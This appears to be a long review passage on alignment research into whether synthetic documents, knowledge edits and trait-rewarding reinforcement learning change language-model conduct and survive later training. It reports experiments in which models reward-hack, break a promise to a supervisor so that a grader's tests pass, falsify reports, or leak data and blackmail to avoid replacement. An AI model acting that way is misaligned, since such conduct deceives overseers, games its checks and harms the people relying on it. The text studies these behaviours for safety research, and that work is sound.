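Other studies support the idea that training a model's opinions on one topic also changes its opinions on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics moved its views on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste in the same direction. Most of these effects are on stated opinions, but one is closer to conduct. After training on food-safety answers, the model agreed more readily with users who expressed false beliefs about health.

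In one study, though, documents did better than conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B either on about 3,000 documents favourable to animals or on questions and answers with similar content. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model scored 77% after training on the documents and 40% after training on the question-and-answer pairs. The comparison is uneven because the model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens of answers. The score also measures written moral reasoning, not conduct.

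The content of those documents may matter more. They presented empathy for animals as something that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop, so they were partly about the model itself. In 2025, Anthropic tried the same approach with conduct, training models on documents that described Claude as often cheating to get high scores, or never doing so, but included no examples of the cheating. According to Brazilek and Tidmarsh, such work has shown that documents about language models cheating more make models cheat more, and documents about them cheating less have the opposite effect.

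### Knowing a character and playing it

A model can also learn a description of a character but not act on it until something leads it to take on that character. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented three characters, each with two unrelated traits. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. For each character, the researchers trained models on 1,000 documents, mixed with ordinary web text.

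After this training alone, the models never showed the second trait. When the researchers then trained them on question-and-answer pairs that showed only the harmless first trait, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. Without the documents, the same question-and-answer training never produced it. Training on a similar trait instead, such as an interest in chemistry, produced it in at most 10% of responses.

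A prompt was enough to produce the effect without further training. When told to explain science like a rubber duck, the Qwen3.5-9B model trained on the documents also discouraged friendships in 45% of its responses. The figures for the other two characters were 47% and 56%.

Each rate comes from only ten questions, asked ten times each, and a model can write that it wants to conquer humanity without trying to do so. Discouraging a user from seeing friends is closer to real conduct, since chatbots do give advice. The result suggests that documents about a character mostly create a link between its traits. A document describing an honest assistant may therefore do nothing until the model identifies itself with that assistant, and a test right after document training can miss both good and bad effects.

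### Gemini's traits

Researchers at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to make that identification happen in Gemini 3 Flash, a large commercial model, by adapting a method called model spec midtraining. They started from a traits document, a short list of good qualities that they wanted the model to have. The training had two stages:

1. **Documents.** The model trained on generated forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has these traits.
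2. **Chats.** The model trained on single questions from users and answers that displayed a trait. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote these answers with the relevant part of the traits document in its instructions, and the researchers removed the instructions before training.

The chats were all about giving difficult advice. For the safety tests, the researchers deliberately chose situations that differed from this:

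| Test | Situation | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | The model plays a therapist over many turns, and another model plays a client with growing delusions | Confirming the delusions |
| ODCV | The model has tools and is under strong pressure to reach a performance target | Breaking a constraint to reach it |
| Agentic misalignment | The model handles emails and meets a conflict with its goal or a threat to its autonomy | Harmful acts such as leaking information |
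| Audit | Another model spends five turns trying to provoke a breach of a particular trait | Breaching the trait |

Chat training improved results on all four alignment tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Document training improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of chat training. Two of the tests involve using tools, so the results are evidence about simulated conduct as well as conversation. The audit is the least independent test because the researchers used it to improve their method.

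They also measured whether the models knew the traits, with open questions such as "What are three important values?" Document training raised these scores much more than chat training did. But here too, the early document-trained models could name the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Good scores for knowledge came before good scores for behaviour, though better documents did later affect conduct.

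Getting document training to work took many weeks, and early attempts often caused severe losses of ability. It helped to start from a pretrained checkpoint (a version of the model saved before chat training). The researchers suspect that training on documents after chat training had made the model forget basic chat skills. In the final versions, general ability and coding scores were mostly flat. The synthetic chats contained no tool use, and some models got worse at it. Such losses can distort a safety test, because a model that can't use a tool may invent a reason for not using it, which looks like a principled refusal.

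The models also learned unintended patterns. To teach a trait called "appropriate agency", the researchers wrote examples in which the model asks for clarification of a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Training data of the form "in situation X, do Y" can teach a model to do Y even when X is absent, because every example contains Y. The documents that worked best also explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them.

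This would be a serious risk for a value like keeping promises. If keeping the promise is the right choice in every training example, the office assistant may finish the report even when a colleague needs an ambulance.

### Opposite beliefs about what is rewarded

The clearest evidence that an inserted belief can drive conduct comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) inserted claims about what other parties want to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning pursue their grader's approval instead of what users or developers intend, which they call reward-seeking. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but the model returns 4 because the text also contains a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers.

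Inserting one belief doesn't show why a model's behavior changes. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) to ordinary loops, and starts writing them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may be trying to please users, having inferred that they like comprehensions too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

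They therefore trained two copies of the same model on opposite worlds. In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and the users prefer loops, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The measure is

gap = P(comprehension | grader prefers it, users don't) − P(comprehension | users prefer it, grader doesn't)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, split evenly between the two parties. The documents described only what each party wants, so the models had no examples of a model acting on it to imitate.

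The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its coding task without that tool. The inserted documents set honesty against finishing the task. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

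| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This result concerns conduct because the model either uses the tool or doesn't. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise and then used the tool. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, but the difference also appeared in a second test, where a model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

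Training on the same claims affected the late checkpoint much more than the early one. On the belief-desire account, this is because further reinforcement learning had strengthened the desire that the belief works through. The late checkpoint might instead have absorbed the documents better, but tests of coding style count against that explanation, because conflicts between two parties other than the grader affected late checkpoints only slightly more than early ones. Models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. The average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, though only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

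The late checkpoint still broke promises at close to its original rate after training on the documents about a grader that rewards finishing. After training on the opposite set, it went from breaking most promises to keeping 91% of them. A developer could take this as good news, because 20 million tokens of documents made a model honest in a situation where it had usually lied.

But the model's honesty then depended on a false belief about its grader. If it later learned the truth, or concluded that nobody was grading, it would no longer have a reason to keep its word. The documents also closely matched the test, since they described agents having to choose between admitting failure and secretly breaking a rule. Højmark and colleagues report that models recalled the inserted claims much less often in some other environments.

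The same account could explain why Sutradhar and Roger's email assistant acted on its goal more often when it received the goal as an instruction, since models have learned to follow instructions.

### Rewarding the conduct itself

If a belief needs a suitable desire, a developer could train the desire directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tried this at OpenAI without first training on synthetic documents. They wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields from health to engineering. In one conversation, a user wants to publish a medical claim that the assistant had supported with a study nobody can find, and a good answer retracts the claim.

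The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests and scored an average of 9.1 points higher across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The tests covered deception, cheating on code and dishonest use of tools, although the trait conversations didn't train tool use.

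The effect also carried over to other fields. A model trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a control experiment, training on the same conversations from all the fields but rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any of ten tests. So the gains came from rewarding the conduct, since exposure to situations that call for it was not enough.

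Jagadeesh and colleagues then put the models under pressure with prompts that assigned them a persona. These are average scores on five health and mental-health tests:

| Persona in the prompt | Ordinary training | Trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives forbidden mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

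The trait-trained model resisted the harmful personas much better but responded to the helpful one about as much as the other model did.

Training it to give bad medical advice also did less harm to its general behavior. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't isolate the effect of the traits, because any long reinforcement learning might have the same protective effect.

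Part of the improvement could come from the trait-trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. When the researchers counted only cases where both models answered, trait training still improved results on 19 of 20 tests. Scores on science, mathematics, coding and following instructions were no lower than before.

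This is broader evidence of changed conduct than any of the document studies offers, though the effects can't be compared directly because the studies used different models and tests. But the work on reward-seeking makes clear that a model that has learned to satisfy graders would also do well on tests of honesty, because it can predict that graders reward honesty. Trait training still helped on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, which are harder for a model to recognize as tests, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

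The contrastive method could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give the trait-trained model documents in which graders reward finishing the task at any cost, then ask it to make a promise that would hinder finishing the task.

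## Whether inserted beliefs survive and steer later training

Developers seldom release a model straight after inserting a belief or value. They then train it on conversations, coding tasks or a customer's data, which can change the same weights. The model has to keep acting on the inserted belief or value after this training. Most training examples can teach more than one lesson, so ideally the insertion also influences which one the model learns.

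Suppose a developer writes the belief that promises matter into the office assistant, then trains it on thousands of examples of an assistant delivering a promised report on time. The examples fit both "keep your promises" and "finish the oldest task first". An assistant that already values promises should learn the first rule. If it learns the second instead, it may still praise promises when asked, but delay a promised report whenever it has an older task to finish.

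### Edited facts after ordinary finetuning

Research on locate-and-edit changes has mostly looked at persistence, and at facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models and then finetuned them on unrelated questions, mostly multiple-choice tests of common sense. These are the efficacy scores for 1,000 zsRE edits:

| Model and editor | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
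|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Finetuning usually removed some edits and sometimes most of them, but the pattern is irregular. Full finetuning did almost nothing to the edits in GPT-J, yet it destroyed about three quarters of AlphaEdit's in Llama 2. (The MEMIT figures for Llama 2 are doubtful, because the paper gives exactly the same ones for CounterFact.)

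AlphaEdit generally lost more of its edits than MEMIT did. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because AlphaEdit protects old knowledge by writing new facts into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so finetuning can change those directions without affecting its training error. That can't be the full explanation, since finetuning also tends to make little change to directions that don't affect its training error.

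Wen and Zhang (2025) found, in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, that finetuning generally erased a much larger share of edited facts than of facts learned in pretraining. They edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled well and tracked 100 others that it had learned in pretraining. Before finetuning, they removed any training text that shared a keyword with these facts. Editing itself lowered the model's recall of the pretrained facts from 100% to around 80%, and finetuning then barely changed that figure. But with one editor, MALMEN, the model kept about as many edited facts as pretrained ones in three of the four finetuning tasks.

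A high probability right after editing is a poor sign that an inserted belief will last. In one case, Wen and Zhang used ROME to make a model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and the edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. This fell to 29.7% after less than half a pass of training on unrelated web text, and after two passes "Apple" was no longer among the top three answers. On average, edited answers started above 99% and answers learned in pretraining started at about 60%, but the pretrained answers lasted longer.

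The original answer, "Microsoft", didn't come back either. After finetuning, the model's top answer was "Intel". Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing with an edit that had moved someone's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia. When the edit wore off, the model answered "London". Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing old knowledge, but the masks that Holmov and colleagues trained could restore most old answers, so the old fact may still be in the weights even when the model doesn't give it as its answer. If values behave the same way, an edit about promises that wears off could leave the assistant with a priority that its original training didn't produce and the developer didn't intend.

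Freezing some layers during finetuning can help edits survive. When Wen and Zhang trained only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. But freezing only the edited layers doesn't fully protect the edits. When Cheng and colleagues did this with 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, efficacy still fell from 96% to 72%, presumably because the other layers no longer processed the edited layers' output in the same way. A developer who releases a model's weights also can't control which layers other people train.

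### Model spec midtraining

Training on documents has had more success, at least when the later training agrees with them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) introduced the two-stage method that Google DeepMind later adapted for Gemini. The model first trains on documents that discuss a model spec (a developer's text on how the model should behave) and the reasons behind it. It then trains on matching chats.

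Their cheese experiment tests whether the documents can steer this finetuning:

1. They wrote two specs that recommend the same cheeses for different reasons. One bases the choices on affordability, the other on a preference for American things.
2. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second.
3. They finetuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie and gave no sign of which reason was right.
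4. They asked both copies about subjects that the chats never mentioned.

The first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats were identical, so the difference must come from the documents. But copies that had general chat training without the cheese chats showed the values less strongly, so the documents didn't produce the full effect by themselves. This resembles the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, in which training on one trait of an invented character brought out the other.

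To test conduct rather than stated preferences, Li and colleagues used the agentic misalignment test that Google DeepMind also ran. In it, an email agent learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Their spec on self-preservation explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The finetuning consisted of single questions and answers, with no tools or emails.

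Training on documents and then finetuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Finetuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without training on the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone also did much worse than the combination.

The documents also reduced the amount of finetuning data needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the finetuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. In Qwen2.5-32B, finetuning alone needed about 40 times as many examples to match the results of documents plus finetuning. In Qwen3-32B, it needed 60 times as many without written reasoning and 10 times as many with it. These ratios don't count the documents themselves. With the most data, finetuning alone on written reasoning matched the combined method in Qwen3-32B, and both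 brought harmful actions close to zero. The documents may therefore add little when a developer can train extensively on written reasoning, though a harder test might still reveal a difference.

Explaining the spec's rules also helped. Models trained on a spec that only listed rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% when the spec added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules.

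This is good evidence that documents can shape how a model behaves in simulations, and Google DeepMind's results with Gemini's traits support the same conclusion. The test differed from the finetuning in format but was close to the documents in subject, since both the spec and the temptation in the test concerned self-preservation. The finetuning always supported the documents, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when later training ignores or contradicts them.

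### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used documents about AI systems in general. They worried that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI might learn to act treacherously. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and made about 1% of the training text synthetic. In one version, the synthetic text described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and in another it described systems behaving badly.

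They then asked each model to choose between two actions in short scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The model trained without synthetic documents picked the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved systems. On questions with no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Documents about badly behaved systems had much less effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51%.

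Most of this difference survived later training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without synthetic documents. But the later safety training was mostly about toxic or dangerous requests and rarely about deception or power-seeking, so little of it was likely to change what the model had learned from the documents.

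Brazilek and Tidmarsh, whose documents favoured animals, had a less encouraging result. After finetuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, their document-trained model's score on animal welfare fell from 77% to 48%, while the model trained on questions and answers stayed at about 41%. After 5,000 examples the two were nearly equal, at 52.2% and 51.7%. The documents had lost their advantage, though both models may still have held the value, since both had learned from pro-animal material. Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a model that was already a chat assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues inserted their documents before any chat training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this difference may explain the conflicting results.

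OpenAI researchers then tested the midtraining part of Tice and colleagues' dataset on a far more capable model, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of this model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

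The results depended on how closely a test resembled the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions from the original study.** The versions came out in the expected order, but closer together than in the smaller models. The researchers write that effects near the documents tended to disappear with reasoning training, although their detailed results still show a clear gap on these questions.
- **Chat tests.** On five of seven tests, the good and the bad documents led to similar scores. On another, which measures concern for people's wellbeing, the model with the bad documents did better. The model with the good ones did better only on a blackmail scenario.
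- **Tests with tools.** These included impossible coding tasks and chances to break rules secretly. The three versions had no significant difference in their average scores.

In chat, training on either kind of document left the model at least as well aligned as training on neither. OpenAI suggests that both kinds made alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in the story behaved. If so, the model learned from the documents to notice a certain kind of situation, but not how to behave in it. A developer who measured only the benefit of the good documents, without also testing the bad ones, would have missed this.

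### Teaching a model that cheating is acceptable

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) combines three ideas in a harder test, in which the inserted belief had to prevent harm from later training.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a model asked to write a program might make it exit before any tests run, so that none can fail. Emergent misalignment occurs when bad behaviour learned in a narrow kind of training spreads to unrelated situations. Models that learn to reward hack in coding tasks may start to deceive people or undermine oversight elsewhere, perhaps because they have learned to associate cheating with bad intentions in general.

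Inoculation prompting reduces this spread. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits the cheating, for example by explaining that cheating helps find weaknesses in the tests. The model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to become hostile because the cheating was permitted. The developer removes the instruction after training.

A developer can do this only while they control the training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to insert the permission beforehand, as a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, from an imagined world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model passed the belief-depth tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking favorably, defended it in debate and approved of examples of its own cheating.

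They then gave the model reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. Afterwards they measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour, and two came from simulated jobs where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct.

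The documents made things worse. The four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, this one gives the largest difference, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1/126, or 0.008. Ordinary inoculation prompting kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

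Some of the harm came before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the blackmail score from about 0 to 0.9, for reasons that Jose and Stastny can't fully explain. Without that test, the averages are:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

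The same training in cheating therefore did about four times as much damage to a model that called cheating acceptable.

In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that reward hack also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Learning to reward hack doesn't normally make Llama more consequentialist, but it did after training on these documents, and the model gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices much more often. Training on the documents alone had no comparable effect.

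Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association that steers later training, but do not easily override an old one. A great deal of pretraining text connects cheating with bad character. Training on a few hundred million tokens of documents can change the model's statements about cheating without removing that connection. It may even strengthen the connection, because the documents mention cheating and alignment together so often.

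The failure may have another cause. In the sample document Jose and Stastny publish, a good AI system finds a loophole and tells its developers about it. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the loophole, whether or not it told anyone. Silent cheating would still be wrong by that document's standard. They acknowledge that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better. The second experiment also measured stated moral reasoning, whereas the first included simulated conduct, so the two differ in more than the age of the association.

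They also mention a related failure by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), who tried to limit the harm from training a model to help with any request. Khursheed and colleagues combined synthetic documents with chats based on a constitution. Adding the documents did not improve alignment over the chats alone, and the models showed more conditional misalignment, which appears only in certain contexts.

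### Permission under a new name

If old associations are the obstacle, attaching the permission to something the model has never seen might help. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion weights. The token named a quarantine in which AI systems may misbehave for research purposes. They trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents about this quarantine. They then finetuned it on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with a prompt that placed it in the quarantine, and tested it without that prompt.

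The model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not the documents. Its misalignment on other kinds of test was 17%, compared with 41%. So the documents gave the new token a meaning that affected what the model learned later. The model still learned harmless features of the advice, such as answering in German.

But ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well, and the benefit didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt also brought back some of the misbehaviour, even without the new token. The method doesn't solve the problem Jose and Stastny set out to solve, because the developer still has to add the token to the prompts during the later training.

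### When a few examples disagree

The clearest measurements of how much contrary training a value can withstand come from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), in which models assigned crews to trading ships in a fictional world. A model could either follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had few runs that year, or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crews. Because the world is fictional, the pretraining data contains no rules about it that the documents would have to override.

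They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other. They then finetuned the copies on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict. In a second version, 164 of the finetuning examples, or 2%, showed the choice that goes against the documents.

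| Motive in the documents | Finetuning examples | Test choices that follow the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both motives | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fit both motives | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The experiments in the first and third rows repeated the success of the cheese experiment with a much larger model and with choices in a simulated job. The other two show how easily the method can fail. The contrary examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, and the documents contained more than a thousand times as many. Baines and colleagues tried up to a billion tokens of documents, but adding more didn't solve the problem.

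An ideal reasoner would do something similar. Suppose the documents give it odds of 9 to 1 that the charter is the right motive. An example that fits both motives leaves these odds unchanged, however many there are. Each contrary example multiplies them by

P(example | charter) / P(example | profit)

If such an example is only 10% more likely under the profit motive, 164 of them multiply the odds by (1/1.1)¹⁶⁴, or about one in six million. The documents can determine which of two lessons a model learns when the training data fit both, but they can't override data that consistently favour one. A network isn't an ideal reasoner, and the real model still followed the charter 13% of the time. Even so, a value may look fragile partly because the model learned correctly from the only examples that distinguish the motives.

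Asking the model wouldn't have revealed the change. In conversation, the version that followed the charter and the version that had switched to pursuing profit gave answers that showed about equal knowledge of the charter's rules, and they were about equally likely to express a preference for rules over profit.

The kind of later training mattered too. In another model, Gemma 4 26B, the documents raised charter choices by 34 percentage points over a control after supervised finetuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous tasks without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Finding the lowest price is also much simpler than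 applying the charter, so reinforcement learning might favor it.

In another test, the finetuning clearly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Documents about all seven rules raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of those two rules in the documents with general descriptions. This is a problem for alignment because developers want documents to cover situations they can't demonstrate.

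### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Tokens of documents | Later training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, email agent | 41 million | Chats that follow the spec | Far fewer harmful actions |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion | General chat and safety training | Mostly persisted in written choices |
| OpenAI | 340 million | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Little beyond questions like the documents |
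| Jose and Stastny, cheating is acceptable | 200 million | Rewards for cheating | More misalignment |
| Jose and Stastny, cheaters are consequentialists | 59 million | Rewards for cheating | More consequentialist reasoning |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million | Examples that fit both motives | Decided the motive |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million | The same, with 2% contrary examples | Mostly lost |

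The amount of text can't be the main explanation, because the two experiments with the fewest tokens both succeeded. Much larger amounts might still help with old associations. Jose and Stastny note that their training was probably small compared with what companies use for their specs and constitutions, and Tice and colleagues had good results with billions of tokens.

The difference between new and old associations fits the two experiments by Jose and Stastny but fits the others less well. The Qwen models already had a strong tendency to protect themselves, and Li and colleagues almost eliminated it. The charter was entirely new, yet 164 examples overrode it. An old association may just be one where the model has already seen many examples contrary to the documents. If so, the outcome would depend on how much other training supports the documents.

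The order of training doesn't explain the different results either. Li and colleagues trained their email agents on the documents when the agents were already chat models, and the method still worked. OpenAI trained its model on them before its reasoning training, and the model gained little.

The documents' content probably matters more. OpenAI used stories about other AI systems. Li and colleagues used explanations of principles and the reasons for them, and found that the explanations reduced misuse of the rules. This is a plausible guess, because no study has compared the two kinds of document with the same model and the same later training.

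The best-supported explanation is that the documents' effect depends on whether later training demonstrates what they describe. Li and colleagues needed both the documents and the matching chats to get their effect. OpenAI's later training contained no demonstrations of good character, and Jose and Stastny's rewarded behaviour that models associate with bad character. The documents linking consequentialism to cheating had an effect only after the model began to cheat. On this account, documents mainly affect how broadly a model generalises from what training demonstrates, so they can extend good training to new situations but can't replace it.

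A developer who wants the office assistant to keep its promises would then have to check the rest of its training closely. Suppose the assistant later trains on 10,000 office tasks, with an automatic grader that rewards it for the number of requests it completes. If breaking a promise earns a higher score in 200 of those tasks, they make up 2% of the total, the same share that overturned the charter.
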